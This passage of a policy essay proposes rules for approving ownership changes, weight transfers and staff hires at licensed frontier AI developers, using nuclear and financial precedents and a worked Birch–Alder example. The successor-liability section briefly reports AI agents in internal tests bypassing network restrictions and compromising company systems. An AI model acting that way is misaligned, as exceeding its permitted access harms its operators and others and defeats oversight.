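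The rules for smaller licenses, which cover radioactive materials, are more useful on past violations. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-25, Rev. 1* (1994) asks for full information 90 days before a sale. The NRC expects the buyer to accept responsibility in writing for open inspection findings and any resulting penalties, unless the buyer proposes an alternative or the seller promises to resolve them first. The NRC also won't authorize the change until the seller has handed over its records on radiation doses, waste and spills. The equivalent records for Alder would be its incident reports and test results.

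Despite section 184, control of licensed companies has sometimes changed without the NRC's knowledge. The owners of one company sold all of its stock on January 1, 1996, and did not tell the NRC until March (NRC, 2024). Another license came under new control the same month, and the NRC learned of it only in the fall of 1997 (NRC, 2024). The NRC issued notices of violation in both cases. Staff guidance has also been looser than the statute. In one case involving two subsidiaries with licenses for uranium or thorium, the NRC staff thought the sale of their parent needed no approval if the subsidiaries kept their names and most of their operating staff. Under that reading, Birch could buy Alder without a review if it kept Alder's name and waited a while before replacing its staff.

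### Approval and notice

The most important rule for an AI licensing law is to require the regulator's approval before an acquisition closes, because any later remedy gives the buyer time to copy the weights. The law should not let buyers close before the regulator decides, as FINRA does, or treat the regulator's silence as approval, as Britain does.

Notice alone is too weak for a change of control, as the CFTC found with FTX. But it takes little work and suits smaller events, such as a shareholder's stake passing 5 percent or the departure of a head of security. Notice works better if the regulator can step in afterward, as under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government screen purchases for security risks. According to Bristows, in the year to March 2026 the government called in 54 of 1,220 notified purchases for a closer look, along with six that nobody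 had notified.

A regulator should discover most unreported deals because there are so few frontier developers to watch, but it may not discover them in time. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that 42 of that year's 1,324 notifications were retrospective.

### Tests of owners and managers

Tests of owners have often failed to catch capable liars. They are still worth having, because the regulator can refuse a buyer for a false or missing answer, which is much easier to prove than fraud. The most useful questions for the buyer of an AI developer are who will choose the next training run after the purchase, who will have access to the weights, and who will pay for security. A vague test of "reputation" would add little and be easy to abuse.

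Tests of managers fit AI better, provided they cover only a few posts. The most important people to test are those who can start a training run, release a model or grant access to its weights. The regulator should approve their successors for the first few years after a sale, as happens at industrial banks. The evidence that such tests improve conduct in British finance is weak, but reviewing perhaps ten people at each developer would be a small burden.

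Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose an independent team inside each developer with authority to halt a defined list of actions. The person holding that authority would not report to the chief executive. If a developer already had such a team, the regulator could require the buyer to keep it. That would give Alder some protection against bad decisions by managers who had passed every test.

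### Successor liability and separate subsidiaries

Successor liability is useful mainly for making buyers investigate, and it can do little about catastrophic harm. It also has to cover incidents that neither side recognized before the sale. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If a company in that position had been sold in June, both parties could have answered the regulator's questions honestly and still missed the incident. A second audit some months after closing would be a sensible precaution.

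A separate subsidiary works when the owner mainly wants a financial return. In 1999 AmerGen, half of which belonged to British Energy, took over a reactor at Three Mile Island. American law barred foreign control of reactors, so the NRC required a plan under which AmerGen's other owner, the American utility PECO, kept control of safety decisions. Only U.S. citizens could make them. The NRC (2016) starts a new review if it learns that the degree of foreign control has changed. (Congress has since loosened the ban. The NRC proposed the NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control or Domination* (2026) in April, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Locks Down Foreign Control Rules for U.S. Reactors* (2026) gives July 7 as the effective date of the changes.)

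British Energy could earn its share of the profits without controlling operations. A pension fund that bought a third of Alder could accept similar terms. Birch could not, because it wants Alder's models and researchers. For a buyer like Birch, separation makes sense only as a temporary measure while the regulator decides.

### Transfers of weights and technology

AI law would have to depart furthest from financial law in how it reviews asset transfers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company safety frameworks and government thresholds cover what developers must do as their models become more capable, but say little about who else may obtain those capabilities. The nearest financial equivalents are the EU's notice requirement for large transfers of bank assets and FINRA's review of large asset sales, but both measure the assets' value rather than how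 dangerous they are.

In 2022 Britain stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision chip design to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The license would have let the company develop, make and sell products using the technology without buying any part of the university. According to Taylor Wessing (2022), the government treated the license as control over an asset covered by the 2021 act. Of these cases, this is the closest precedent for a regulator refusing the license in a license-and-hire deal.

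The parties did not have to file, however. Stevens & Bolton notes that the duty to notify applied only to purchases of companies, so the parties to this asset deal notified the government voluntarily. The UK government lists AI among the 17 areas in which some purchases require notice. It now plans to narrow that duty for AI and expand it for data centers, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). A frontier AI law should require a filing for sales of model weights, because a careless seller won't file voluntarily.

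Oversight also needs to continue after consent to a transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sending a frontier model's weights to licensed companies in several countries. It compares those companies to nuclear power plants, which need monitoring so that nobody diverts their fuel. The companies would be monitored for copying of the weights and for fine-tuning that creates dangerous capabilities.

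### A draft rule

The rule below combines the parts of the financial rules that would work for frontier AI developers. Its numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would need to check them against real data on ownership and staffing.

1. A buyer needs the regulator's written consent before reaching 10, 25 or 50 percent of the votes in a license holder or its parent. People who act together count as one buyer, and each filing includes the lender's records. A smaller shareholder also needs consent if it can appoint a director, veto a training run, or supply more than 25 percent of the license holder's computing power.
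2. A license holder needs consent before it gives anyone a copy of the unpublished weights of a covered model, or moves them to another country. A model is covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if it has a dangerous capability on the regulator's list. The recipient needs its own license to run the model.
3. A company needs consent to hire 20 percent of a license holder's technical staff within 24 months, or a third of the people named in the license, if it also pays the license holder or its shareholders. If a license holder loses that many people for any reason, it can't start a covered training run until the regulator confirms, within 10 working days, that it still qualifies.
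4. Whoever chooses the design, data, size or timing of a covered training run is its operator and needs a license, even if another company does the work. A customer that pays for more than 25 percent of a run must file the contract 30 working days before the run starts.
5. The regulator has 10 working days to accept a filing or list what is missing, and then 60 to decide. A request for information stops the clock until the answer arrives. Silence is never consent, but after the deadline the buyer can ask a court to order a decision within 20 working days. A reorganization under the same ultimate owner gets a shorter review of 15 working days.
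6. Until the regulator consents, the buyer's people have no access to weights, training code or unreleased models, and no say in training. An independent examiner can test the models and give the buyer the results.
7. The developer's duties, and any orders about a model, follow the weights to whoever receives them. The seller remains liable for its own past conduct. A new parent accepts responsibility in writing for unresolved incidents and guarantees up to $2 billion of the developer's liabilities.
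8. For three years after a change of control, the regulator approves anyone who can start a covered run, release a model or grant access to weights.

The regulator would refuse if it would not have licensed the company as it will operate after the deal.

Some of this wording has precedents in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute that favors liability law over licensing. It treats 25 percent of the votes or a "controlling influence" as control. Anyone who sets the objectives of training and directs it counts as a developer, as does anyone who fine-tunes an existing model. The theft of unreleased weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody has been hurt. These definitions would close several gaps in the New York and California laws.

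The capability test in the second paragraph matters because, as training methods improve, a model could become as dangerous as today's largest with much less computing power. A rule based only on the number of training operations would then cover the wrong models. Developers' safety frameworks already define capability thresholds that the regulator could start from.

### Birch's five routes under the draft rule

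Suppose Alder has 400 technical staff, 12 of whom its license names, and its best model used 3 × 10^26 operations.

Birch first buys 6 percent of Alder's votes. It also supplies 30 percent of Alder's computing power, so it needs consent despite the small stake. If it then lends money to three friends who buy 8 percent each, the four together hold 30 percent of the votes. The lender's records should reveal this arrangement, although a determined buyer could use a lender that lies.

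Birch then applies to buy all of Alder. The regulator accepts the filing on March 1, 2027, so without a pause it would have to decide by May 24, ignoring public holidays. On April 26, after 40 working days, it asks for a security audit, which pauses the deadline. Birch delivers the audit 45 working days later, on June 28, and the regulator has until July 26, its remaining 20 working days, to decide. Alder's own managers run the company for the whole period, and Birch has seen test results but no weights.

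The regulator refuses because the directors who lied about safety tests would control Alder. If Birch replaced them and passed the audit, it might deserve approval. The $2 billion guarantee would then add to Alder's $1 billion in value, raising the expected loss to Birch's group in the earlier example of the stolen model from $10 million to $30 million. This is still only 3 percent of the expected damage, so the guarantee can't replace the review.

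Control of Alder changes whether Birch merges a subsidiary into Alder or Alder merges into Birch. In the second case, the weights also pass to another company.

Suppose Birch buys a model from Alder, whose accounts show $1 billion in total assets and value the model at $30 million. That is 3 percent of the total, so a 10 percent test like the EU's would not apply to the sale. The draft rule requires consent because the model is covered, and Birch can't run it without a license. Birch could still pay for ordinary access to the model and train a smaller one on its answers. The draft covers that only if the new model is itself covered, and regulating every customer who learns from a model's output would be impractical.

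In a license-and-hire deal, Birch offers jobs to 70 of Alder's engineers and pays $300 million for a license. Those engineers are only 17.5 percent of the technical staff, but they include five of the 12 named people, so Birch needs consent. If Birch hires the same 70 without paying Alder or its shareholders, it doesn't need consent, but Alder must pause new covered runs while the regulator checks whether Alder still qualifies. A rival could poach staff just to stall Alder, so the check has to take days, not months.

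The hiring rule deliberately allows most of Alder's team to move to Birch one by one over several years. Preventing this would mean stopping individuals from changing jobs, and it would trap the employees most likely to leave a careless developer.

Finally, Birch asks Alder to train a model for it with 2 × 10^26 operations. Because Birch chooses the design and data, it is the operator and needs a license. A hospital that has Alder adapt a model for reading scans, and uses it on Alder's servers, doesn't have to file anything. A customer that pays 40 percent of the cost of a run and asks only for better results in chemistry is harder to classify. It has to file, and the regulator has to decide from the contract who controls the run. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when a plant's operator doesn't own it. Under its procedures, the NRC examines the contract between the owner and the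 operator as part of the financial review.

### Would owner review protect incumbents?

Companies that already have licenses would be the easiest buyers to approve, so a small developer looking for a buyer might have only three very large companies to choose from. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar concern about licensing, and a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress said that new requirements for AI companies should not bar new entrants.

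Leaving out the review would not help newcomers much, because licenses would then have a resale price, as they did in Australia, and the richest companies could pay it. Newcomers would benefit more if regulators processed new applications quickly and competition authorities could block purchases that concentrate the industry. The objection is still partly right, because every review favors a buyer with an experienced legal department, and losing one independent company matters more among so few developers than it would among thousands of brokerages.

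### Rescues

A developer that runs out of money may need a buyer within days, and its security could deteriorate while the regulator reviews the sale. Lenders might also refuse to lend if they could not seize anything valuable. Section 184 addresses the lenders' concern by allowing mortgages on nuclear plants, subject to safety rules when creditors enforce them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creditor regulations* (2012) gives the NRC's consent to such mortgages in advance, without individual applications.

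An AI law could let lenders take security over data centers and shares in the same way, while the weights stay frozen until an approved owner takes over. The regulator could also vet several possible rescuers in advance each year. For an urgent sale, it could approve an independent manager within five working days to keep the staff paid and the weights secure, and review the buyer at the normal pace. Because these measures might not produce a buyer, the law would also need a plan for closing a developer safely, including who would store or delete its models.

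### Political use of approval

A government could use the power to approve owners to reward friends or punish critics. China gave no reasons when it ordered the Manus deal reversed. Congress could easily write a law that is too loose. Wilkins reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the head of the new AI department total authority to define "advanced" AI. If that official could also decide who may own a developer, companies would have good reason to be careful about what they said in public.

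*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the procedures built into approval regulation would protect developers who feel wronged. A closed list of grounds for refusal, written reasons and a right to appeal would help, but they do little when a buyer withdraws after a private warning. The regulator should therefore also publish the number of withdrawals and the concerns it raised in each case, leaving out trade secrets.

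Britain's 2021 act suggests that a government can use a broad power sparingly. Goodwin reports that 98.9 percent of transactions went ahead without intervention in the latest year, and that the government blocked one acquisition and issued nine final orders. But a low rate of refusal does not show that the refusals were fair, and one unfair refusal would matter a great deal in an industry this small.

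### Delay

Twelve weeks is a long time in AI, and reviews often take longer than their official limits suggest. The NRC warns its staff that a late review can cause "significant financial penalties" for everyone involved. In Britain, the government is taking longer to accept filings under the 2021 act, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*. The statutory clock doesn't start until the government accepts a filing, so the draft rule sets a ten-day limit for acceptance.

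The public would lose less from the delay than Birch would, because Alder could keep training models under its existing managers throughout the review. The greater risk is that Alder's staff get tired of the uncertainty and leave. Consent should also expire if the parties wait too long to close. In April 2026, the NRC consented to the transfer of a permit for a medical isotope plant, and that consent lasts one year, according to PolicyRisk's *SHINE Nuke Tech Shifts License to New Entity* (2026). Six months would be safer for an AI developer, because its next model may be far more capable.

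### Moving abroad

A developer might move to a country without such a rule, as Manus moved to Singapore before its sale. The draft rule treats moving weights abroad as a transfer, so Alder would need consent before it moved its existing models. Foreign companies would also need a license to deploy if they sell to customers in the country, and developers would find it hard to give up a large market.

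These measures would not stop researchers from leaving and starting again elsewhere, but they would need many chips, and the regulator could use those chips to enforce its rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could require a time-limited cryptographic license for very large training runs. If control of a developer changed without the regulator's consent, the regulator could decline to renew that license wherever the chips were. This would stop new runs of that size but not the use of copied weights on ordinary chips.

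Similar rules in other countries would address the relocation problem more completely, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls for international agreements and export controls. Until such agreements exist, relocation is a stronger objection to strict licensing as a whole than to owner review. A company willing to operate under a license has little reason to leave the country just because future buyers will need approval, unless its owners plan to sell to someone who would be rejected.
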